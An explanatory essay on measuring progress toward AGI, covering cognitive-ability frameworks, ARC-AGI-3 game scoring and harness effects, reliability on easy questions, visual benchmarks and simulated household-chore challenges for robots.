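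Judging whether a video is physically possible looked harder, because the best models did little better than guessing. Khoja and Hiscott still expected ordinary progress to help. They thought only memory storage needed a breakthrough, though probably not a new paradigm, and they were least sure when that would come. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A model can't reach that score without earning points for memory storage, because the other nine abilities add up to only 90 points.

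This forecast is hard to check. In August 2026, the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and nobody seems to have published a full profile of a 2026 model. Some of the clearest recent progress could barely raise the total. *Technical Performance*, part of Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index, reports that frontier models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. But GPT-5 already had 9 out of 10 for knowledge and full marks for mathematics, so even a model that proves new theorems scores no higher in mathematics than GPT-5 did.

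Results are mixed on the abilities where points were still available. OpenAI's later GPT-5.5 did especially well on abstract visual puzzles, which should help with on-the-spot reasoning, but it was more likely than its competitors to give wrong answers confidently. In MindCube, one of the working memory tests, the test-taker sees a scene from a few angles and then has to say where things are. GPT-5 scored 59.7%, well below the pass mark of 90%. According to Epoch AI, people score about 95% on a subset of the questions and frontier models still score far lower, though the public leaderboard it uses may not include the newest models.

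Memory storage is the hardest ability to judge. Fable 5.2 worked on an operating system for eight days, which shows that agents can keep a long project going. But an agent can do that by saving files and rereading them later, which is close to what Hendrycks and colleagues call a contortion.

### DeepMind's framework

In March 2026, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a different list and a different way of scoring it in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. They name eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition means knowing and controlling one's own thinking, such as noticing that one is unsure. Executive functions include planning and resisting a habitual response. Two further faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine the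 basic ones.

Mathematics and reading are not separate faculties here, which matters because they are among the things models do best. In the Hendrycks battery, knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics account for 29 of GPT-5's 57 points. If those three counted as a single ability, GPT-5's average would fall to 47% with no change in what it can do.

In the DeepMind procedure, testers first give the AI a broad set of tasks for each faculty, preferably private ones that could not have been in its training data. They then give the same tasks to a large sample of adults with at least a high school education, under the same conditions and with the same tools. Finally, they calculate the percentage of those people the AI beats on each faculty. The result is a profile of ten percentiles, with no total score.

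This fixes a weakness in the earlier score. *A Definition of AGI* sets its own standard for 100%, and few adults would meet it. Full marks require competition-level mathematics, a result in the top tenth on a visual reasoning test, and near-perfect recall of a list of 10 to 20 words two days later. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their reference person has mastered everything the score covers, and that a college degree would not be enough.

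Percentiles can be similarly misleading. Most people do not score above the median on all ten faculties, so an AI that does is not merely average. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. They are related, so the true share is higher, but still less than half.

The two frameworks also treat tools differently. Hendrycks and colleagues switch off external tools for many tests, including those for memory storage. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose its components and users never interact with the model alone. They concede that this makes a model's measured intelligence depend on its harness, and that a memory test no longer measures what a system remembers if the system can search the internet. An agent that keeps good notes could therefore do well on memory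 under Burnell and colleagues' framework but fail under Hendrycks and colleagues'.

The DeepMind framework has led to new tests, but nobody seems to have combined them with results from a representative sample of people to build a full profile of a frontier model. The profiles in the paper are of hypothetical systems. Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, the abilities that most lacked good tests. In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, zxsimon describes building the test that won the prize for executive functions.

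### Whether human tests suit machines

Factor analysis can only find abilities on which people differ. If every adult can do something about equally well, such as telling a cup from its shadow, that ability never appears on the list, even though a machine could fail at it. Hendrycks and colleagues had to go beyond the theory to cover some of these abilities, for example by asking whether a scene in a video could really happen.

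The theory also describes how abilities correlate in people, and they may correlate differently in models. A person's on-the-spot reasoning predicts their other scores well. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that this holds for AI, and they give each ability the same weight because they don't know which ones matter most in a machine. This uncertainty is a reason not to favor any ability, but it doesn't show that hearing matters as much as reasoning, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out that responses to researchers' claim to see general intelligence in GPT-4 divided along much the same lines as psychologists' dispute over *g*.

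*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that, even with the right list of abilities, a test may measure one thing in a person and another in a model. Decades of use with people show that examiners can give a test consistently, but not that it measures the same property in a machine or that a given score means the same thing for two models with different designs.

Several of the tests may not measure the same ability in a model as in a person. Repeating a list of words is hard for a person, who has to remember them, but a language model still has the words in its prompt. The visual IQ test seems to measure reasoning in people but largely visual perception in models. Speed depends partly on the computer and the network connection, so Burnell and colleagues left it off their list of faculties and would measure it separately. Published exam questions may also have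 been in a model's training data. Hendrycks and colleagues tell graders to reword questions and try similar ones, which helps with memorized answers but not with the other problems.

A defender can reply that it doesn't matter how a system gets the answer. Burnell and colleagues take roughly this view, defining their faculties by what a system achieves and leaving open how it does so. For someone who needs a list repeated, a model that reads it from the prompt is as good as a person who remembers it. But a memory test is useful in people partly because it helps predict how they will handle untested tasks, and a model that passes the same test by other means may not handle those tasks in the same way. Burnell and colleagues agree that researchers still need to find out how strengths and weaknesses on their faculties relate to practical work.

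The battery also barely tests whether an AI can act on its own. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that the definition excludes autonomous agency and does not state whether performing well when prompted is enough. Planning is worth one point out of 100. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict which jobs AI will automate, so a model could score close to 100% and still be unable to complete a building project.

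### Measuring generality instead

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that testers should measure generality directly instead of trying to measure intelligence. They think intelligence tests for AI often assume that some fixed set of tasks will always represent intelligence, and that a hidden trait called intelligence explains success on those tasks. They doubt both assumptions, and neither is needed to find out how widely a model performs well.

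Their example is a robot that has to play handball, badminton and polo. An engineer who tunes it only for handball and badminton may find that it fails at polo, and one who looks for a single underlying "athletic intelligence" may find that the games make conflicting demands. Improving its average performance across all three doesn't require assuming that skill at two games carries over to the third, or that one ability underlies them all. Formally, generality is the model's expected success on a task drawn at random from some distribution of tasks. As evidence that intelligence tests mislead, Dhar and colleagues show that models with higher scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles don't always do better on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. The comparison is weakened by the fact that people may prefer a pleasant answer to a correct one.

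Two models can have the same average score even if one fails only on the hardest tasks and the other only on trivial ones. Dhar and colleagues therefore also plot success against difficulty and measure how widely the successes are spread. A model that solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it has a small spread, and they count it as more general than a model whose successes are scattered.

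This second measure is useful only alongside the level of difficulty a system can reach. Suppose one system solves every task up to difficulty 2 and nothing harder, while another solves every task up to difficulty 8. By the formula, the first is eight times as general, although the second can do everything the first can and much more.

Expected success, like Goertzel's version of the universal intelligence formula, depends on which tasks the evaluator chooses. Dhar and colleagues ask for a diverse and representative sample at the time of testing, so the tasks can change as people find new uses for AI. But the evaluator still has to decide what the sample should represent. Frontier models would score above nearly everyone if it were weighted toward mathematics and programming, but below most adults if it were weighted toward housework.

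## Learning unfamiliar games: ARC-AGI-3

A list of skills doesn't show how quickly a system could learn one that isn't on it. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that a system's intelligence is its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account its priors (what it has built in from the start), its experience, and how hard it is to get from these to the new tasks. By this definition, if two beginners reach the same standard at chess, one after 50 games and the other after 5,000, the first is more intelligent, other things being equal.

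The definition resembles Yudkowsky's division of optimization power by resources, with experience as the resource. Chollet worried that developers can produce skill through unlimited practice or enough built-in knowledge. A program made this way can become very good at any number of tasks and still fail at the next one. A fair test therefore needs tasks that are new to the machine. Chollet also thought that testers should compare general AI with people, and that both should start from similar basic knowledge. This led him to puzzles that people can solve without training and that nobody can prepare for by memorizing answers.

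### The earlier puzzles

Chollet published the first version of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), called ARC-AGI-1, in the same year. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The test-taker works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. People need about 30 seconds per puzzle. According to Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored only 5% in 2024, but in December of that year o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing.

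ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that take people about five minutes. At first o3 scored 3%, while the average person scored 60%, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. By November 2026 GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8%, according to *Results* from ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet and Mike Knoop set up to run the tests.

The foundation suspects that some models had already practiced on ARC-style puzzles. When it tested Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used ARC's number code for colors, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the code. The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains how a developer could have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions, millions of times. Each test puzzle would still have its own rule, but the model would already have a great deal of relevant experience, which Chollet's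 definition is meant to control for.

### 135 games without instructions

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaced the puzzles with games. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) called this the first major change of format since 2019 and expressed hope that it would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI learn. The foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 with 135 games.

Each game takes place on a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colors. The player has at most five action keys, an undo key and the ability to click on a cell. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. A model is told that it is playing a game, that it should win and how to submit a move, but not what winning involves.

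In the game code-named cd82, for example, one key turns a container and another dips it in paint. The player must discover this by trying the keys (exploration) and work out how the container's direction affects the result (modeling). The player must also realize the aim is to copy a pattern in the top left corner (goal-setting), then choose the right sequence of turns and dips (planning). In later levels, the player has to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

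The designers allowed the games to rely only on basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics and other agents. They banned letters, numbers, pictures of familiar things and conventions such as green for "go". Every game had to have several mechanics and at least six levels. The first level is easy enough that random play sometimes succeeds, but later levels were designed so that a million random moves would not beat any of them.

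Anyone can play 25 of the games, which have 183 levels in total according to *Schema* (2026). The foundation uses another 55 to test commercial models and keeps the last 55 for an annual competition. These 110 hidden games are harder than the public ones and share few mechanics with them, so tuning a system to the public games helps it little on the hidden ones.

### How well people did

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that 458 members of the public tried the games at a test center in San Francisco. (The technical report gives the number as 486, across 414 candidate games.) Participants received about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. Nobody told them the games had anything to do with AI. They had one attempt at each game. Staff asked them to finish after 20 minutes and stopped them after 30. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

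The foundation's often-repeated statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means only that at least two people completed every level of each game, which was its requirement for keeping a game. In the records it published for the 25 public games, testers completed all the levels in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, while only two of 14 finished another. The hidden games are harder, so a typical tester probably completed fewer than 42% of them.

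### How the scoring works

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. An action is any move that affects the game, so a model can reason for as long as it likes between moves without losing points. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the current rule for each level that the AI completes:

level score = (human baseline's actions ÷ AI's actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

If the human baseline is 10 actions, an AI that also takes 10 scores 100% for the level. One that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 would score 1%, although the foundation stops a model after five times the baseline. An AI that doesn't complete the level scores zero.

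The game score is an average of the level scores, weighted by level number, so level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. An AI that completes the first five levels of a six-level game in the baseline number of actions scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) ÷ 21, or 71%. If it takes twice as many actions on each of those levels, it scores 18%. The game score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so using fewer actions than people on the early levels can't make up for missing the last one. The final score is the average across all games.

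Critics complained about the squaring soon after the launch, because it gives a slow success almost as low a score as a failure. A model that finished every game using three times as many moves as people would score 11%. The foundation replies that without squaring, a system could earn substantial credit by trying nearly everything. That is reasonable for a measure of learning efficiency, but a model that scores 11% may be able to complete more than 11% of the games.

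The other complaint concerned the human baseline, which the foundation did change in April. At launch, the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported, and no level could score more than 100%. The foundation replaced the second-best player with the median and raised the maximum for a level to 115%, after finding that the best runs sometimes depended on a lucky early choice and that one poor level could spoil an otherwise excellent game. The changes added only about half a percentage point to scores, so the old baseline was not why AI did so badly in the spring.

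Even the new baseline is above typical human performance, because it is the median only among people who completed a level. It is also calculated separately for each level, so a score of 100% means matching the median finisher on every level. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) used the foundation's records to estimate that the average tester would have scored 48%. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, put the human score above 90%, which is hard to reconcile with the completion rates.

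### From under 1% to 100%

In March the best frontier model scored below 1%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in early July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% two weeks later. The table gives each model's score on the standard harness, which is the same for every company, and its best score on the foundation's list. For the later models, the best score is much higher than the standard one. The standard scores for October and November come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

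| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Best listed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Gemini 4 Carbon has a best score of 99.1%. Smaller models are still far behind. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in October but only 2.8% on the games.

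On the same harness, the ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 7.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% with GPT-6 Astra, an enormous improvement for two months. Many reports in September compared Sol's 7.8% with a score of 99.9% for Astra, but The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that those two scores came from different harnesses.

### What the two harnesses do

With the standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write in its replies. According to OpenAI's July article, the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to interpret the game afresh each time from only its past moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the history once it passed 175,000 characters. At one character for each of a screen's 4,096 cells, that limit allows only about 40 screens, and some games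 last for hundreds of moves.

OpenAI turned on two settings it already used in its own products. One kept the model's private reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarized older history instead of dropping it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced a sixth as much output. The adapter behind Astra's 99.9% score also does both.

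The results for Astra suggest that most of its difficulty came from losing its earlier reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", compared with 62.7% on the standard harness at maximum effort. Surprisingly, "none" beat "low" on the standard harness, by 35.2% to 17.5%. Perhaps a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in its replies, which it keeps.

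The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because the human testers could remember why they had made their last move. A model on the standard harness has only its notes to rely on, so it needs to be good at keeping notes as well as at solving games. The foundation prefers the standard harness because it wants to compare companies' models under identical conditions, and it thinks a future AGI should be able to cope with those conditions. It may be right, but the testers did not have to work under them.

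Some harnesses give a model an unfair advantage. Before the launch, researchers at Duke University built one around a few of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The foundation also released a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Chollet objected to harnesses that contain knowledge about the test, but accepted general settings like OpenAI's that any customer can use, provided testers report them. The foundation now publishes both kinds of result.

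People also saw each screen as a colored picture, while models got it as text. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, more than planning, determines how well systems do. The foundation disagrees, because Opus 4.6 mastered a game in the same text format when given the right harness. This shows that the format didn't make that game impossible, but it may still have made it harder than it was for people.

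### From scattered observations to working rules

The harness can't explain everything, because the models also play differently. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recordings from the spring, when GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. The most common failure was noticing what a key did without understanding how it fitted into the game. In cd82, the painting game, Opus 4.7 had found the key that turns the container by move four and the key that dips it by move six, but it never used them together to copy the pattern.

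The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated one as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle, when the task was to combine keys. In another game, it correctly described a mirror effect, then moved on to theories based on Tetris, Frogger and Pong.

Sometimes a model completed a level despite having a false theory of how the game worked. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of the game ka59 in 37 moves while acting on the mistaken theory that a click teleports the character. On the second level, which required pushing and matching shapes, it inferred that it had to click each target to fill it, and it never recovered.

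By July, Claude Opus 5 was translating games into algebra and writing equations for reflections, which the foundation had not seen a model do before. GPT-6 Astra went further by inventing a shorthand for each game that recorded where the objects were, what each control did and which steps remained. Only four of the 11 people who tried one of these games completed it. Astra's notes for that game include the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are the colors of two moving parts. Another note matches each operation to where on the screen the player clicks to perform it.

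The spring models made many of the same observations, but Astra connected them into rules and used those rules to plan whole sequences of moves. Its notes were also short enough to carry from turn to turn. In a separate experiment, the foundation let Astra write and run programs. Astra built a maze solver for one game and extended it as guards and moving patrols appeared. The foundation treats that result as the combined performance of a model and its tools, because the human testers had no computer or even a scratch pad.

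### Fewer moves than people

With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The final score does not reflect most of this advantage because each level's score is capped at 115%. Without the cap, a level completed in half the baseline's actions would earn 400%.

This surprised the foundation, which had expected that even an AI able to finish the games would need much more exploration than a person. It now thinks frontier models either fail to understand a game or, once they understand it, play about as efficiently as people.

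The comparison has limits. The testers had little reason to save moves, since their bonus depended on completing games within a time limit. A person who wants to know what a key does can press it five times in two seconds, while a model may write pages of reasoning before pressing it once. The result shows that Astra needed less experience of each game than people did, which is what Chollet's definition is about, but not that it needed less thought. It may not have used less energy either, since the brain uses very little.

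Experience from before the game is harder to account for. The action count starts at the first screen, but a model may have trained on thousands of similar games since the format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises this possibility for Opus 5. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, than it did on ARC-AGI-3. When one game combined its rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 scored below Opus 4.8. Ning thinks the pattern is consistent with training on games of this kind, though it can't show what Anthropic did.

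Astra's result would still have value even with practice of this sort, because the hidden games were new to it and the testers had presumably played video games too. But Chollet's definition covers all of a learner's experience, and the foundation measured only experience within each game.

### Whether passing the test means AGI

The foundation called Astra's result a major milestone and a "step-function change" in what frontier models can do, but did not claim that Astra is AGI. Knoop wrote that there was not yet enough evidence for that. The foundation had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games are small closed worlds with fixed goals and consistent rules, so they lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

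Someone who thinks the gap has closed can quote the ARC Prize Foundation's earlier statements. It had written that the world could declare AGI once an artificial system "matches the learning efficiency of humans". When it released the human data, it said that AGI did not yet exist and called the data "the receipt". Chollet had defended the low scores in March by arguing that a general intelligence should handle any new task that ordinary people can handle without help. If losing to people on these games was evidence that AI lacked general intelligence, then outperforming people on them should count as evidence that AI has it.

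It should count for something, but success is less informative than failure. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. A system that fails at one kind of easy task doesn't meet that definition, but one that succeeds may still fail at other kinds. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the related concern that Chollet's approach, a test built from one class of puzzle, may measure aptitude for that class instead of general intelligence. On that view, the March scores were also weaker evidence than they seemed, since a model could be bad at grid games and good at learning other things.

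The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 early in 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. It has said from the start that the gap between AI and people keeps shifting, so the benchmark needs new versions. Because it designs each version around tasks that AI still does badly, the first models tested on the new one will probably score low. Low scores would show that some gap remains, but not how much of the range of human abilities it covers.

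## Tasks that are easy for people: simple questions and household chores

Tasks that almost everyone finds easy have long shown the limits of machines. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at checkers and on some intelligence tests, but giving them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around was very hard. This became known as Moravec's paradox.

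The usual explanation, which Moravec also gave, is evolutionary. Animals have been seeing, balancing and grasping for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has refined these skills so far that people use them without effort. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, and people find it hard because they are not very good at it, so a machine has less to match.

Another explanation is that machines lack the right data. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that language models learn from billions of pages of text, while each piece of robot training data has to come from a robot doing something or from a detailed simulation of one. People have written a great deal about law and mathematics, but hardly anything about how to hold a wet glass. If the main problem is data, progress in perception and movement could speed up as soon as someone collects or generates enough, whereas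 it should stay slow if evolution found something that engineers will struggle to rediscover.

The paradox also has exceptions. Driving relies on sight and movement, yet by late 2025 Waymo's driverless taxis were making about 450,000 trips a week in five American cities, mostly in good weather and with people available to take over remotely. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, but people rarely remark on them.

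### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, November 2026) is a test of simple questions. In one, the test-taker sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count the mugs in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, they have to name the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

Kelly and colleagues started with elementary AI mistakes that people had shared on social media. They identified the narrow skills involved, such as counting objects or obeying a formatting rule, and wrote new questions for each skill. Each question had to be easy to explain, require no expertise and make a frontier model look absurd if it failed. In May and June, they gave five models four attempts each at the questions and kept only those that some model got wrong at least once.

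The finished test has 136 of these questions. Each has three variants, which change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). A question and its variants form a family of four prompts, for a total of 544 prompts. Kelly and colleagues gave them to 18 models, without web search or the ability to run code. To pass a family, a model has to answer each of the four prompts correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers.

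The top five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but on average they got only 85.8% of questions right on every repeat and every close variant. This share is called the reliability floor. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest floor, at 92.4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest of the five, at 80.5%. Claude Fable 5.2, which led Artificial Analysis's overall ranking that month, had a floor of 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models had a floor of 18.6%.

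A floor of 85.8% is actually higher than the single-try scores would suggest. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors were independent, the chance of 16 correct answers in a row would be

0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61

so it would pass only about 61% of families. The errors must therefore cluster on particular questions. Over 136 families, a 97% success rate means about 65 wrong answers out of 2,176. If they fell at random, they would spoil about 52 families, but the top five models failed only about 19 each on average. That leaves between three and four wrong answers in each failed family.

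Those three or four errors could come from one variant the model almost always gets wrong, or from occasional slips on all four variants. Asking again would help with occasional slips, but not with a variant the model consistently gets wrong. Each of the top five models solved every family at least once, but a single success is weak evidence of ability when the answer is a small number that a model could guess.

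A model tends to make its mistakes on the same few questions each time, but this is less reassuring for long jobs, because their steps usually differ from each other. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, notes that a model with these single-try scores can still fail most tasks that have many steps. At 97% per step, the chance of finishing a task without an error falls below half at 23 steps. An ordinary job should go better than this calculation suggests, because Kelly and colleagues picked questions that models tend to fail.

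Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture made up 31%, and miscounting objects another 23%. The test has more prompts with pictures (316) than without (228), but models also got prompts with pictures wrong about twice as often. Letting models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols. This makes sense if the mistake happens when the model first reads the image, since a model that sees only five of six mugs will not find the sixth by reasoning for longer.

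### Whether people would pass

People took part only to check that the questions were easy. According to Faisal, four raters tried each original question, and Kelly and colleagues kept the question only if at least three raters got it right. The raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. The best models scored higher, at 96% to 98%, even though they also had to answer the variants.

A person who was right 90.8% of the time, with independent errors, would get 16 answers in a row right only 21% of the time. The true figure would be higher because people's errors cluster too, but how much higher cannot be estimated from the raters' single attempts. So the test does not establish that people are more reliable than frontier models at simple questions. People and models may differ in the kind of mistake they make. A rater who miscounts the mugs has probably been careless and would notice on a second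 look, whereas a model may miscount them every time.

The selection of questions also favored people, because Kelly and colleagues kept questions that most raters answered correctly and at least one model had failed. A test made of questions that every model answers correctly and at least one person in five gets wrong, such as multiplying four-digit numbers, would make people look very unreliable. Because of this selection, a 3% error rate on *Humanity's First Exam* is weak evidence of how often models fail at easy questions in general.

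The way the questions were chosen does not make the test especially hard for the best models. A question could be included if just one of five models missed it once in four attempts. The five included a small, cheap model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and all of them were older than the models that now lead the test.

Google is running a contest until December 15, with $50,000 in prizes, for everyday questions that current models still get wrong. Contestants who search hard enough will find such questions as long as models have any weakness of this kind. The number of questions contestants have to try before finding a failure would therefore measure the remaining gap better than models' scores on the questions they submit.

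### Reading a scene

The gap is much larger on some visual tests. In October the AI company Elorian and the data company Scale AI released Humanity's Sixth Sense, a set of 522 questions about what a picture or video implies but doesn't show directly. Examples include whether two more books would fit on a library shelf and which way the wind is blowing, judging by a flag. On the leaderboard in Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), people scored 93.1% and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%. The leaderboard has no details about who the people were.

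In the six examples that Elorian published, three frontier models gave the same wrong answer on all three attempts, which fits the idea that visual mistakes tend to be consistent. Some of the gap may come from strict grading, because an answer earns nothing unless it meets every requirement. For example, on a question about where a traveler in a painting entered the frame, the models lost the point for choosing the lower-left side because the official answer is the bottom edge. But strict grading is unlikely to explain a gap of 40 percentage points.

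Frontier models beat people on another test of spatial judgment. *FlowBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed each participant a single image and described a movement, such as sliding an object a certain number of centimeters to the left. The participant then answered a multiple-choice question about the resulting scene, such as which of several objects would be closest. Some images came from videos of real robots working at tables, and others from simulated homes.

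| | Real tabletops | Simulated homes |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 37.6% | 35.8% |
| People | 77.2% | 64.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning | 89.9% | 60.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, minimum reasoning | 85.3% | 56.6% |

The people were 12 volunteers from the researchers' own laboratory. They gave 403 answers about the real tabletops but only 120 about the simulated homes, so their lead over Astra in the homes could easily be due to chance. Liu and colleagues also gave people and models different subsets of the questions. The tabletop result is more reliable, since Astra's lead of almost 13 points is well outside the margin of error for the human score. However, the models may have seen the tabletop videos in training, because the videos are public.

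The volunteers often answered as if nothing had moved. They were right on 84% of questions when the movement left the answer unchanged, but on only 68.5% when it changed the answer. They also did badly when a question depended on an exact distance, and two of them said that judging centimeters from a single image felt unnatural. In a real kitchen, a person would lean over to look or move the cup to find out. FlowBench therefore tests people's spatial reasoning without most of the methods they normally use for it, while *Humanity's First Exam* and Humanity's Sixth Sense include more of the quick, rough judgments that people make all day.

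FlowBench also provides some evidence for the data explanation of Moravec's paradox. Liu and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on about 420,000 automatically generated questions about simulated homes. Its score on new simulated scenes rose from 46.9% to 76.3%, 12 points above the volunteers' score. Its score on the real tabletops also rose, from 42.7% to 59.6%, without training on any real images, but remained well below the human score.

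### Where the 12% figure comes from

For current AI systems, answering a question about a cup is easier than washing it. The 2026 AI Index states in its highlights that robots succeed in only 12% of "real household tasks". The only matching number in its robotics chapter is 12.4%, the share of tasks that the winning team completed in the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, where simulated robots work in virtual homes. The tasks are real only in the sense that they came from surveys asking people which chores they would like a robot to do.

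The winning team, Robot Learning Collective, also earned about 26% in partial credit, which is the fraction of a task's goals that the robot achieves. A robot that puts away four of five dishes would earn 80% without completing the task. The team found that the chores its robot never completed were generally possible, but usually contained one tricky step that required either very precise handling or a sequence of actions slightly beyond the model's ability.

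The AI Index contrasts the 12% with a score of 89.4% on RLBench, a set of 18 short tasks such as stacking objects, and attributes the difference to homes being less predictable than laboratories. But RLBench is also a simulation, so the comparison is between short and long simulated tasks.

### Chores in the second half of 2026

Results improved a great deal within a year. The 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge had 100 chores instead of 50, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal, in seven virtual homes instead of three. It also cut the time limit from 2 to 1.5 times the average time of the human demonstrations. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that the second-placed team completed 41.2% of attempts on the private test and scored 61.5% with partial credit. The contest ranks teams by partial credit, so the winner must have scored higher on that measure.

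| System | Chores | Completed | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Learning Collective, 2025 winner | 50, private test | 12.4% | 26% |
| He and colleagues, 2026 runner-up | 100, private test | 41.2% | 61.5% |
| A²-MEAS, 2026 | 100, public test | 45.4% | 64.1% |

*Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes the last system, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. It completed 88 of the 100 chores at least once on the public test. Anyone can practice on that test's starting positions, so the result is not directly comparable with one from the private test.

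Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, who won in 2025, improved their system by training it for longer (*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, 2026). Its partial-credit score on the 50 chores from 2025 rose from 26% to 37%. The improved system came ninth, so most of the gain among the top entries came from new methods, more computing or both.

Much of the difficulty is keeping track of the job. A kitchen can look the same before and after a robot has checked the fridge, so a robot that relies only on its current view may repeat a step or skip one. In He and colleagues' system, the main model receives the last two seconds of video, and a separate model estimates how far through the chore the robot is. Recovering from a mistake is also hard. A robot may pick up a dropped object but hold it at an angle that makes it impossible to put down in the right place.

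A general-purpose model can now do some of these chores without any training designed for robots. Larchenko and colleagues let GPT-6 Astra control the robot on 14 chores through software tools for looking and moving, after it had practiced on other versions of the same chores. Astra scored 64%, counting partial credit, compared with 11% for their specially trained model. They had chosen those 14 chores because Astra did better on them in trials, so the gap would be smaller across all 100. In another system, from a group called SenseNova, Astra worked from notes prepared from human demonstrations and completed 37% of the 100 chores with one try at each (He et al.).

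That result is evidence of breadth, since the same model also solves unfamiliar games and research problems. But the model took more than 400 minutes on average to prepare and carry out each chore, while people operating the robot needed about six.

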